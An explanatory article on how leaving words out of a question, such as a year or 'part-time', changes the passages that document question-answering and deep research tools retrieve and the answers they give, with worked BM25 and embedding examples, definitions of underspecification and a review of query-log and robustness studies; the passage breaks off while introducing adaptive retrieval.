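# How leaving words out of a question changes the answers AI tools give about documents

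## How document question-answering tools turn a query into an answer

A document question-answering tool is software that answers ordinary-language questions from a set of documents. People use such tools on contracts, company policies, financial reports and research papers, usually because the documents are too long or too many to read through. Examples include Google's NotebookLM, the projects feature of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's file search for software developers. Each uses a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It can therefore write an answer when its input contains a question and some source text.

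A query is the question as the user types it. People often leave out a word that would have narrowed it, such as a year, a place or a group of people, because it seems obvious to them. How much the omission affects the answer depends on how the tool processes the remaining words.

In an invented example, a company's 2026 staff handbook grants 28 days of paid leave to full-time staff and 17 to part-time staff. The 2025 edition, still on file, grants 25 and 15. Neither edition provides for any other kind of leave. A part-time employee wants to know their entitlement for 2026. The full query, which states everything the employee has in mind, is "How many days of paid leave do part-time staff get in 2026?" and the answer is 17.

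### Searching first, then answering

Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool searches for passages and a language model then answers from them. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that was not in its training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. RAG adds the retrieved passages to the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged.

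Before anyone asks a question, the tool cuts every document into passages, called chunks, and builds an index of them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, a chunk is by default 800 tokens long (roughly 600 English words) and shares 400 of them with its neighbour. A token is a word or part of one. Cutting a document this way can separate related information. If the words "2026 edition" appear only on the handbook's cover, the chunk with the leave figures may not include the year.

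OpenAI's *File search* explains that in the company's current product, the model's output determines whether a query leads to a search. An older guide, OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, covers an interface that the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, but it sets out the steps clearly. In that interface, the tool rewords the query, splits it if it is complex, searches, reranks the results, and then answers.

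Rewording is an optional step meant to turn a conversational question into something closer to a search phrase. It can drop a word the user typed. In one of OpenAI's sample rewrites, a question about safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which leaves out "transporting".

The retriever is the part of a RAG tool that searches the documents and ranks passages by how well they match the query. One of the two main kinds, the word-matching retriever, looks for the query's own terms in each passage. The standard word-matching method, BM25, is decades old and still hard to beat on names, product codes and other rare strings. However, it cannot connect "annual leave" with "holiday entitlement", because the two phrases share no words.

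An embedding retriever avoids this problem. It uses a trained model to convert the query and each passage into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks highest the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. OpenAI gives the example query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on a simple measure of shared words but 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on embedding similarity. Many products, including OpenAI's file search, run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. Tang and colleagues consider this a robust default because the two methods tend to fail on different queries.

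The tool passes only the top-ranked passages to the language model. OpenAI's older tool passed on at most 20 chunks, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for models of the GPT-4 generation, which is exactly enough for 20 full-length chunks. Experimental set-ups can pass on much less text. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, passed on five documents and cut each to 100 words. A passage ranked below the cutoff has no influence on the answer. Tang and colleagues point out that a tool that searches only once cannot recover from a bad first query.

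Developers can add rules at this stage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing duplicates and preferring recent sources. A preference for recent sources would favour the handbook's 2026 edition even if the query didn't include a year. Removing duplicates is riskier because two editions of the same page may differ only in their figures.

In the last step, the tool combines the selected passages and the query into a single input for the model, which writes a reply with citations. In the procedure OpenAI describes, this input contains the user's original query, even if the search used a different version. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, a citation in NotebookLM is a direct quotation that the reader can open in its place in the source. OpenAI's file search names the files but includes the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them. In both tools,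 the citations lead only to text used for the answer, so a reader cannot use them to find passages that the search ranked too low to select.

A RAG tool uses the query twice, first to search for documents and then to write the answer. Perçin and colleagues tested the two stages separately. To isolate the writing stage, they gave three language models the right documents and varied only the question. Vaguer wording, such as "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" instead of a question beginning "When does", still generally lowered scores.

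They also compared the losses in the complete pipeline with the losses at each stage, and the result depended on the material. For one pairing of retriever and model, on general questions answered from Wikipedia, the effect of vaguer wording on the final answer correlated more strongly with its effect on the search (0.30) than with its effect on the writing stage (0.15). On biomedical questions the order reversed, with correlations of 0.15 for the search and 0.33 for the writing stage. These results make it hard to blame the search alone, but the correlations are weak and come from small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The team also designed the rewordings to keep the meaning roughly intact, so the figures do not measure what happens when a user drops a word the answer depends on.

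### Reading the whole document

A tool can skip the search and give the model all the documents if they fit in its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *What are projects?* says that on paid plans, a Claude project switches to RAG automatically when its files approach the context limit, which raises the project's capacity by up to ten times. In 2024, Google's *General Information* described a similar arrangement for NotebookLM, which needed retrieval once a notebook outgrew the window.

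Here the user's wording affects only the step where the model writes its answer. Both editions of the handbook are in the context window, so the model receives all four leave figures, including the 17, whatever the employee typed. Leaving out "part-time" can only make it unclear which figure to report.

Tang and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model reading the full text beat retrieval by 3.6 to 13.1% on average, but at a much higher price. They add that the usual test questions suit full reading because each needs only a sentence or two of evidence, which fits in a modern context window. By contrast, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends full reading for evidence spread evenly over many documents and RAG for sparse evidence, "assuming accurate retrieval". A leave entitlement in a long handbook is sparse evidence. But a missing word can make retrieval less accurate,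 so the case for RAG looks weaker for incomplete queries than for full ones.

In practice, the designs now overlap. *Chat in NotebookLM* (Agrawal, 2025) announced a window of one million tokens, enough for several long books, but also described a retrieval step that turns one query into a set of intermediate questions and explores the sources beyond the user's initial prompt. Claude projects switch between designs automatically, so adding a few files can change how the same query is processed.

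### Deep research agents

A deep research agent is a tool that runs many searches by itself and writes a long answer with citations. It usually searches the open web, but products from OpenAI and Google also accept the user's own files. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the common pattern as a loop: plan sub-questions, search, read, update, and repeat until there is enough for a report. A run can take tens of minutes.

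*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the last step as r = f(q, D), where r is the report, q is the user's query and D is the pool of documents the agent has collected. The agent therefore uses the query twice, first to start the search and again to write the report.

In between, the agent writes its own search queries. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced the tokens in those queries to the user's query, an earlier search, or a document the agent had already retrieved. They attributed tokens found in none of these to what the model had learned in training. A late search may therefore contain almost none of the user's words. If the first search on the leave question included "full-time", that term could carry over into later searches even though the employee never typed it.

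An agent that searches repeatedly can also follow up on what it finds, which a single search doesn't allow. If it finds that the handbook treats two groups of staff differently, it can go back and look up both. Experiments are needed to show whether agents do this.

Some products consult the user before the work starts. ChatGPT's deep research feature first asks the user questions and then rewrites the request in more detail, according to OpenAI's *Deep research*. The version for developers does neither unless the developer adds those steps; the model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives". Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an optional setting in which the agent first returns a plan for the user to amend or approve. An employee who saw "full-time leave" in such a plan could correct it there.

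### The leave question with words missing

The handbook is small enough that a person can work out by hand what each shortened query leaves unclear. The table lists the answers a careful human reader could reach with both editions and no knowledge of the person asking.

| Query | What a careful reader could answer |
|---|---|
| How many days of paid leave do part-time staff get in 2026? | 17 |
| How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026? | 28 if full-time, 17 if part-time |
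| How many days of paid leave do part-time staff get? | 17 in 2026; 15 in 2025 |
| How many days of paid leave do staff get? | In 2026, 28 if full-time and 17 if part-time; in 2025, 25 and 15 |
| How many days of leave do part-time staff get in 2026? | 17 |

Leaving out "part-time" is more serious than leaving out "in 2026". Without the year, a reader who knows the date would sensibly use the current edition and answer 17, perhaps mentioning that the figure used to be 15. But the handbook gives no reason to prefer either group of employees, so a careful reader who isn't told which one applies has to report both figures or ask.

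Dropping "paid" doesn't change the answer, but only because this handbook covers no other kind of leave. If it also had a clause on unpaid leave, the word would matter. Which words are safe to drop depends on the documents, and someone who uses a tool to avoid reading them is unlikely to know which words those are.

Some tools let people narrow a question without adding words to it. A NotebookLM user can untick the 2025 edition in the list of sources, which serves the same purpose as adding "in 2026" to the question. Developers who use OpenAI's search can restrict it to a range of dates. Earlier turns of the same conversation may also help. Google's *Frequently asked questions* recommends making the question itself more precise.

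Otherwise, the tool has only the typed words to go on. A colleague in the personnel office might know that the person asking works three days a week, but the tool does not. It could reply "Staff get 28 days of paid leave in 2026" and cite the right page of the right edition. For this employee the answer is wrong by 11 days, yet it is as short, definite and well sourced as the correct answer would have been. Wen and colleagues warn that deep research agents can likewise give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended, usually with no sign that any information was missing.

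## What it means for a query to leave something out

An omission is a detail that the user meant and the answer depends on, but that the query doesn't include. A part-time employee who wants their own figure but types only "staff" has left out "part-time", which matters because the handbook gives part-time staff a different figure. The same query omits nothing if the user wants the figures for all staff.

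Let q be the full query, q′ the version the user typed, and D the documents. For any query x, let A(x, D) be the set of answers that the documents support when x is read literally. The missing words matter when A(q′, D) differs from A(q, D).

In the handbook example, the full query has the answer set {17}. Removing "paid" doesn't change the set, removing "part-time" expands it to {17, 28}, and removing "in 2026" expands it to {17, 15}.

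The set can also become undefined. Suppose the employee opens a new chat with "How many do they get in 2026?" Nothing in the chat shows who "they" are or what the employee wants to count. A tool may still produce a number, but the question is too incomplete to answer from the handbook.

Sometimes leaving out a word changes the set of correct answers without making it larger. "What is the most paid leave any part-time employee gets in 2026?" has the answer 17 days. Without "part-time", the answer is 28 days. Each version has exactly one answer, so the shorter one doesn't look incomplete. It leaves something out, but it isn't underspecified, because an underspecified query doesn't settle which of several answers the user wants. A tool that only checks whether a query has several possible answers would miss this omission.

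Counting a query's answers requires a rule for when to treat two of them as different. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose that a query is ambiguous only if some of its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct together. By this rule, 206 questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous in AmbigNQ, a widely used question collection, are not ambiguous. For example, the listed answers to a question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine are a peak, a state and a country.

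The question "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" has two conflicting answers in the handbook, 17 and 28. The answer "28 if full-time, 17 if part-time" conflicts with neither, so a tool can safely give it.

In research questions, too, only some omissions matter. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how the drug methotrexate works in atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, the agent's answer still covered everything the original question required. But when they removed the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about treating bleeding with inhaled tranexamic acid, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

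The definition assumes that the user has a full query in mind, but Wen and colleagues point out that people may not yet understand what they need to know, or may lack the knowledge to express it. For example, a new part-time employee may not know that leave depends on working hours. They mean "the leave that applies to me", and only someone who has read the handbook would know that the query needs the word "part-time".

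### Paraphrases, typing errors, ambiguous words and false premises

A paraphrase rewords a query without changing the correct answer. "What is the 2026 holiday entitlement for part-timers?" shares few words with the full query, but its answer set is still {17}. Dropping "paid" from the full query is also a paraphrase, but only for this handbook.

A typing error usually damages a term without removing it, and most readers will understand "part-tme staff". An error that produces another valid term is worse. If the employee types 2025 instead of 2026, the set becomes {15}, a definite answer to a question they did not mean to ask. A check for missing details would not catch this, because the query does contain a year.

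An ambiguous word, such as "Georgia", has more than one meaning or could refer to more than one thing. "Staff" in the leave question has a single meaning but covers more people than the employee had in mind. Adding a word often solves both problems, which may be why researchers tend to treat them as one.

A false premise is an assumption in the question that the documents contradict. A user who asks "How many days of unpaid leave do part-time staff get in 2026?" assumes that the handbook grants some. It grants none, so the answer set is empty. The question is still complete. More detail from the user would not produce a number, but the tool can respond by correcting the assumption.

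### Is underspecification a kind of ambiguity?

Researchers disagree about how underspecification and ambiguity relate. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) treat underspecified queries as ambiguous. For them, "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because it doesn't give a time. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) make underspecification the broader term. They call a question underspecified if nobody can determine a unique interpretation without more context, and they count words with several meanings as one type of underspecification.

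Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, distinguish ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. They call a request ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, so that it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified if the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing. They take the distinction from *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can ask for a missing fact.

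They also define underspecification mathematically. A problem has a target, such as the number of days of leave, and other variables, some with known values. The target is known if it has the same value in every situation consistent with the available information. Otherwise the problem is underspecified, and its degree k is the smallest number of further variables whose values, once known, would always determine the target.

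The query "How many days of paid leave do staff get?" has k = 2 because it leaves out the type of contract and the year, and learning only one of them still leaves two possible figures. Adding "in 2026" reduces k to 1. Because k describes the worst case, it would still be 2 if part-time leave had been 17 days in both years. Knowing that an employee was part-time would then be enough to answer the query, but a full-time employee would still have to give the year.

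The distinction between underspecified and ambiguous questions works well for the formally stated logic and mathematics problems in the study, but it is harder to apply to questions about documents. "How much paid leave do I get in 2026?" is clear about what the employee wants but lacks a fact about them, so it is underspecified. "How much paid leave do staff get in 2026?" leaves it unclear which staff the employee means, which sounds more like ambiguity. Yet both questions lack the same information and have the same two possible figures as answers, so the tool has the same choices whichever label applies.

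Huang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas nothing in an underspecified request shows that something is missing. They are right about underspecification, since a reader of the leave question has no reason to think contract type matters until they open the handbook. But their claim about ambiguity seems too strong. A reader who knows of only one Georgia will see nothing odd in the question about its capital, and Lee and colleagues classify that question as one whose ambiguity depends on knowledge.

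*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) draws a distinction that fits document questions better. It treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a product of the query and its context together, so the same query can be complete in one context and underspecified in another. Extra context can settle a query, as the paper notes, but adding old editions of a document can also make a complete query underspecified. With only the 2026 handbook on file, "How many days of paid leave do part-time staff get?" has one answer. Once someone uploads the 2025 edition, it has two.

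### Two definitions of robustness

People often call a tool robust if small changes to its input leave its output unchanged. This is the right standard for paraphrases. If A(q, D) and A(q′, D) are the same, the tool should give the same answer to both queries. Perçin and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this, since their rewordings roughly preserved the meaning.

Leaving words out of a query can change which answer is correct. Suppose the answer is 17 for a part-time employee and 28 for a full-time one. A tool that answers 17 both with and without "part-time" in the query looks stable, but the shorter query gives no reason to prefer 17 to 28, so the second answer is a guess unless the tool has other information about the employee. A tool that switches to "28 if full-time, 17 if part-time" is right to do so.

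A response is robust to omission if it fits A(q′, D), the set of answers available for the query as typed. When those answers conflict, the tool can give all of them with their conditions, state which case it is assuming, or ask the user which case applies. When the set is undefined, the tool has to ask what the user meant or state its assumption.

An answer to a shortened query can be scored against the words the user typed or against the full query. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues used the full query, which measures how much the user loses. An agent can do badly on that measure even if it responded sensibly to the words it received. The question about the most paid leave any employee gets is an extreme case, because 28 is the only correct answer to the query as typed but is useless to someone who meant part-time employees.

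Test designers also need to check the documents to see whether deleting words from a question changes its answer. Otherwise, their tests will mix paraphrases with omissions. Giving the same answer to both versions of a question is a success if the shorter version is a paraphrase, but it may be a lucky guess if the shorter version omits something.

### How researchers classify missing information

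Published classifications divide the subject differently. The last column of the table shows where a missing "in 2026" would most naturally fall in each.

| Source | General term | Types | Missing "in 2026" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle | Underspecification | Missing necessary component; undetermined word or reference; undetermined perspective or granularity; undetermined standard or preference | Missing component |
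| Su and Cardie | Ambiguity | Temporal; identity; version; scope; semantic; locale; plus "other" | Temporal or version |
| Wen and colleagues | Underspecification | Scope; terminology; preference | Scope |

Su and Cardie use "scope" to mean the level of detail wanted in an answer. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Wen and colleagues use the word for limits of time, place, population or subject area, which covers much of what Su and Cardie call "temporal" and "locale". Figures for "scope" from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

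Some of these types don't fit neatly under omission. What Wen and colleagues call a missing term is often a precise word that the user has replaced with a vaguer one, such as "pain relievers" for "non-aspirin NSAIDs". Their preference type covers both the criteria for judging something and the format of the answer. Leaving out a format preference, such as a wish for bullet points, changes only the presentation, but leaving out a criterion can change which answers are correct. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle give the example of a request for the "best" smartwatches that doesn't say what makes one best.

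Another problem is that categories can overlap. Lee and colleagues criticise three other classifications because one query can fit several labels, leaving annotators no principled way to choose. Su and Cardie's scheme has the same problem, since a query that omits "in 2026" leaves both the time and the version of the handbook unspecified.

Lee and colleagues' alternative has four classes that do not overlap. Two are for ambiguous queries. Some of these are ambiguous on their surface, such as the fragment "what is the", and others are ambiguous only to someone with the relevant knowledge, such as the Georgia question. The other two are for unambiguous queries, which have either a single fact or bounded set of facts as their answer, or many compatible answers, as with advice on organising a desk. The classes don't identify what kind of information is missing, which a tool needs in order to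 ask the user a useful question.

Language models and people also differ in the types of ambiguity they identify. Su and Cardie compared the two on questions that the models had correctly judged ambiguous. The models identified scope far less often than people did, and identity, where several things share a name, more often. Of the six named types, scope is the closest match for a missing "part-time".

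### What users leave out in practice

Wen and colleagues based their three types on logs from real users. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used the deep research agent DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer didn't meet their expectations, they revised the query and tried again until they were satisfied. The agent could not take follow-up messages, so each attempt had to be a self-contained query.

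The study produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 pairs, or 87%, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Two of the paper's authors examined the pairs independently and then agreed on categories. Scope was missing from 45% of the 176 first queries, terminology from 37% and preferences from 33%. These three types covered 94% of the pairs, and 21% of the first queries lacked more than one type.

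The participants submitted only conversations in which their first attempt had failed, so the 87% is not the share of all queries that leave something out. There were only three participants, all in technical fields, and they cannot represent users in general. The method also can't detect omissions that users never noticed. An employee who accepts "28 days" has no reason to ask again, so the most harmful cases would be missing from a log like this.

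The user may have thought of some of the added information only after reading the first answer, since people learn from an answer and then want something more specific. Comparing the two queries shows that the second has more detail, but not when the user thought of it.

A study that counted every second attempt at a query as a sign of omission would include many paraphrases, so it helps to separate rewordings from corrections. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses "reformulation" only for a repeated request with the same meaning, and calls a correction such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" a repair. By that definition, most of the 176 expanded queries were not reformulations, because they changed what the user was asking for.

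A much larger log comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released 258,935 queries that people put to two research tools between February and August 2025. One tool finds papers, and the other writes a report with citations. The team used a language model to label 30,000 randomly chosen queries.

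Fewer than half of the queries stated any explicit search criterion. About 42% specified something about research methods, 11% the type or quality of publication, and only 5% a time limit. Most queries left out all such criteria even though they averaged 17 words in the paper finder and 37 in the report tool, compared with about 5 in the institute's ordinary academic search engine.

Many users probably wanted papers from any period, so these figures do not show that 95% of them left out a time limit they had in mind. The log records what people typed, and nobody asked them what they meant. Still, one user's feedback on an answer was "Out of date", which suggests that some did have a limit in mind.

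The log contains more direct evidence of the other two types in Wen and colleagues' scheme. Abstract descriptions appeared in 66% of paper-finder queries, against 38% in the ordinary search engine. Haddad and colleagues give the example of "BERT fine-tuning instability" becoming "why some language models behave unpredictably when trained further", which omits the model's name, BERT. In the report tool, 18.8% of users resubmitted almost the same query, as did 14.8% in the paper finder. Most resubmissions made small refinements, such as adding a format instruction or a preferred language. Haddad and colleagues conclude that people often discover a requirement only after seeing the first results.

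There is less evidence from workplaces. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of real queries to an assistant for Adobe's business software. Its labels include underspecified references and malformed or incomplete queries, but it doesn't report how common each is. *Lexara* (2026) covers 16 conversations about data analysis in finance, education and health care. It counts 64 cases in which users relied on the system to work out an implied concept or a field, filter or time unit they had not named. One user asked about "profit" and later realised that in that data it could mean revenue minus cost or net sales. These questions were about data rather than documents, but a company report could raise the same problem.

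Visibly incomplete queries seem to be a small part of the problem. Lee and colleagues searched a log of 10.4 million web queries for signs of missing or broken text and found about 124,000 candidates, just over 1% of the log. They reviewed 6,336 of these and confirmed 1,511, or 24%. Such simple rules would not flag "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" because it is a complete sentence.

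Consumer tools could provide better evidence. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for public guidance, handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people in the weeks after its soft launch in March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). With an average of about two questions per person, many users can't have tried the same question repeatedly. Comparing first and final queries would therefore miss most of what they left out, and researchers would have to ask them what they meant.

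## How a missing word changes which passages are found

If a query leaves out a scope term, a word that limits what the question is about, the right passage can rank below the cutoff and never reach the language model. How far it drops in the ranking depends on the retriever. The effect is easiest to calculate for BM25, the standard word-matching method.

### A worked example with BM25

BM25 gives a passage points for each query word it contains and adds them up. For a passage P and a query Q:

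score(P, Q) = the sum of IDF(w) × TF(w, P) over every word w in Q

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

TF(w, P) = f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of P / average passage length))

The rarity weight, IDF, is higher for words that occur in fewer passages. It depends on N, the number of passages in the collection, and n, the number that contain the word. The term-frequency factor, TF, increases with f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage, but never exceeds k + 1. For the same f, TF is higher in a short passage than in a long one. Developers choose k and b, and this example uses the common values k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

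Suppose an employer's files contain 1,000 passages. "Leave" occurs in 200 of them and "part-time" in 10, which gives rarity weights of about 1.61 and 4.56. The passage with the 17-day entitlement is of average length and contains each word once, so both term-frequency factors equal 1. It scores 1.61 + 4.56 = 6.17 for the query "part-time leave" and 1.61 for "leave" alone, so dropping "part-time" removes about 74% of its score.

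This matters because passages that never mention part-time staff lose nothing. The table compares four passages of average length.

| Passage | Score for "part-time leave" | Score for "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time leave entitlement (each word once) | 6.17 | 1.61 |
| Part-time pension rules ("part-time" once) | 4.56 | 0 |
| Full-time leave entitlement ("leave" three times) | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| How to book leave ("leave" twice) | 2.21 | 2.21 |

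If the query includes "part-time", the right passage is certain to be in the top ten. Only nine other passages contain that word, and a passage without it can score at most 1.61 × 2.2 = 3.54, which is below the right passage's score, however often it repeats "leave". Without "part-time" in the query, any passage of average length that uses "leave" twice scores higher than the right one. OpenAI's older tool passed at most 20 chunks to the model, so 20 such passages among the other 199 would be enough to keep the 17 days from reaching it.

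Real queries have more words, so leaving one out matters less. If "days", "paid" and "staff" each appeared once in the right passage, and in 150, 100 and 300 passages overall, "part-time" would account for 39% of that passage's score instead of 74%. Leaving out "part-time" also matters less if the index splits it at the hyphen, because "part" and "time" are much more common words. If 900 of the 1,000 passages contained "part-time", its weight would be only 0.11, so dropping it would barely change the ranking.

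The effect of a missing word also depends on how the documents are laid out. If the handbook gives both entitlements in one table, a single chunk will probably contain both the 28 and the 17, and the search can find it with or without "part-time". Leaving the word out then affects only the step where the model writes its answer.

A scope term, such as a year, can make a word-matching search less accurate. If the year appears only on the handbook's cover, adding "2026" to the question raises the score of every agenda and calendar that mentions 2026, but not the score of the chunk with the leave figures. The search might work better without the year, although the model still needs it to choose between editions.

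### The same loss in an embedding

An embedding retriever represents the whole query as one list of numbers instead of scoring each word separately, so removing a word shifts the whole list. Many retrievers then compare the query's list with each passage's list by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

A toy embedding with only two numbers shows how a missing word can change which passages are found. The first number represents how much a text is about leave. The second represents the type of contract, with positive values for part-time and negative values for full-time.

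| Query | Similarity to the part-time passage (1, 0.5) | Similarity to the full-time passage (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| With "part-time" (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Without "part-time" (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The right passage loses only 11% of its similarity, compared with 74% of its BM25 score, but it no longer scores higher than the full-time passage. Both would still rank well above a passage on pensions, so the model may receive both figures if the tool passes on several passages. If the tool passes on only one, it is about equally likely to be either.

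Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, so nobody can calculate in advance how much "part-time" contributes, the way they can with BM25. The shorter query would also rarely be exactly halfway between the two passages. If "staff leave" mostly meant full-time leave in the text used to train the embedding model, the full-time passage could rank higher.

### Editions and yearly filings

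This problem is worse when documents are nearly identical. For example, the leave paragraphs in the 2025 and 2026 handbooks may differ only in a year and two figures. If the second number in the toy embedding now represents the year, the two paragraphs might sit at (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). A query that includes "2026" scores 1.00 against the 2026 paragraph and 0.98 against the 2025 one, while a query without the year scores 0.995 against both.

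Even the full query gives the right edition a lead of only 0.02. An irrelevant difference, such as where one chunk begins, could cancel that lead, so users who type the year may still get the old edition.

BM25 separates the editions more clearly, as long as each passage includes its year. If half of the 1,000 passages contain "2026", the word has a weight of 0.69, and including it in the query raises the new edition's score by that amount. Without the year in the query, two passages that differ only in their year get the same score.

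A company's yearly filings can contain many near-copies of the passage a user needs. Suppose a company repeats its paragraph on dividends in ten annual reports and changes only the amount and the date. A query without the year matches all ten equally well. If the tool gives the model five passages and breaks ties at random, the paragraph for the year the user meant has a 50% chance of being included. The near-copies also fill all five places, leaving no room for other passages needed for the answer.

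### Early evidence from the TREC-8 Query Track

Long before language models wrote the answers, researchers noticed that single words influence search results. In 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US standards agency NIST, included a Query Track on this subject. Buckley and Walz (1999) explained in *The TREC-8 Query Track* that average scores don't show how much a system's results vary from topic to topic. The best system in a typical TREC test came first on only about 5 to 10% of topics. The track gathered many queries on each topic to find out why.

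In *The Effect of Query Choice on Information Retrieval*, Liggett and Buckley (2001) analysed the results from eight systems, which each ran 21 wordings of each of 50 topics and produced 8,400 ranked lists in total. Adding or removing one or two words could greatly change how well a system performed. The causes included omitted words, added words and substitutions that changed the meaning, as well as changes that mattered only to the software. Liggett and Buckley stressed the mismatch between the words in queries and the words in documents, which also explains the BM25 example.

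According to Bailey, Moffat and colleagues in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, the organisers warned that the track's data contained "blundered queries" and several versions of the same basic system, so nobody could draw formal conclusions from the full set.

In 2015, Bailey and colleagues took 180 topics from earlier TREC tests, wrote a short story for each to explain why someone might need the information, and asked online participants what they would search for. A single system's scores ranged at least as widely across people's queries as different systems' scores did on one query.

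This design is closer to how people really leave words out, because participants started from a need and chose what to type. In one story, a friend in Britain has started oestrogen treatment, and the participant has to find information about its use in the UK. Someone who typed only "oestrogen treatment" would have left out the country, but the scoring would still have depended on documents relevant to the full story. But people also choose different words for the same thing, and the scores do not separate this effect from the effect of leaving words out.

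Search engines of that period returned a list of documents, so a user could see that the results were about the wrong country and try again. A RAG tool writes an answer from the results, which makes a poor search harder to spot.

### Rewording a question while keeping its meaning

More recent experiments on RAG mostly reword questions while trying to preserve what they ask. Perçin and colleagues tested four retrievers and three language models on three question collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, HotpotQA has questions that need evidence from more than one Wikipedia page, and BioASQ covers biomedicine. The team used five kinds of edit and wrote five versions of each question for each kind.

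The table gives the results for an embedding retriever called BGE and for BM25 applied to the text of the documents. The measure is recall at 5, the percentage of a question's relevant documents that appear in the first five results.

| Collection and retriever | Original | More formal | Wordier | Vaguer | Typing errors in 10% of words | Typing errors in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
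| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

The vaguer versions are the closest to leaving a word out. Some only add "might", but others replace a specific word with a general one, such as "rapper" with "artist". This removes information, much as typing "staff" instead of "part-time staff" does.

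Across all four retrievers, vaguer wording reduced recall by 7% to 34% of its original value. In every collection, both versions of BM25 lost a larger share than both embedding retrievers. This fits how the methods work, since an embedding of "artist" should lie fairly close to one of "rapper", while BM25 treats the two words as unrelated strings.

The team wanted edits that roughly kept the meaning, but it told GPT-4o, which wrote the vaguer versions, to make each question "unclear to answer". Some of these versions probably had more than one correct answer, so the "vaguer" column mixes paraphrases with something like real omissions, in unknown proportions.

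The wordier versions of the queries cut BM25's recall on BioASQ from 45.2 to 25.0, a larger drop than heavy typing errors caused. Every extra word can raise the scores of passages unrelated to the question. A user who wants to narrow a query for a word-matching search should add the scope term and few other words.

Letting the retrievers return more documents did not remove the losses. Perçin and colleagues did not test rerankers, which some tools use to reorder the first results before passing them on.

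Vaguer wording lowered the models' accuracy even when they had the right passages. Typing errors greatly lowered accuracy when the models answered from memory, but the models mostly recovered when given the right documents, especially when only 10% of words had errors. One likely reason for the difference is that a document can show how to spell a name but not which of several groups the user had in mind.

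Search and writing also tend to fail on different queries. *Failing Forward*, a 2026 analysis of four years of TREC questions, identified the hardest quarter of queries for retrieval, for answer writing and for automatic judging. Fewer than 10% of queries were hard for all three. An "ambiguous subject reference" was among the top reasons for failures in retrieval, but not in writing or judging. A language model generated these reasons, and two graduate students checked samples of 50 queries and agreed with its output about 81% of the time. The models in the writing test answered without any documents, so the result is weaker evidence about RAG than about search and writing as separate tasks.

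### Tools that decide whether to search

Some tools don't search for every question. In adaptive RAG, the software first estimates whether the model needs outside information, so a change of wording can affect whether it searches at all, as well as what it finds.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two designs. One searches when the probabilities the model assigns to its next words suggest that it is unsure. In the other, the model writes search queries as part of its reasoning. The team used six question collections, created six machine-made versions of each question, and had 12 volunteers reword 600 questions in two ways each.

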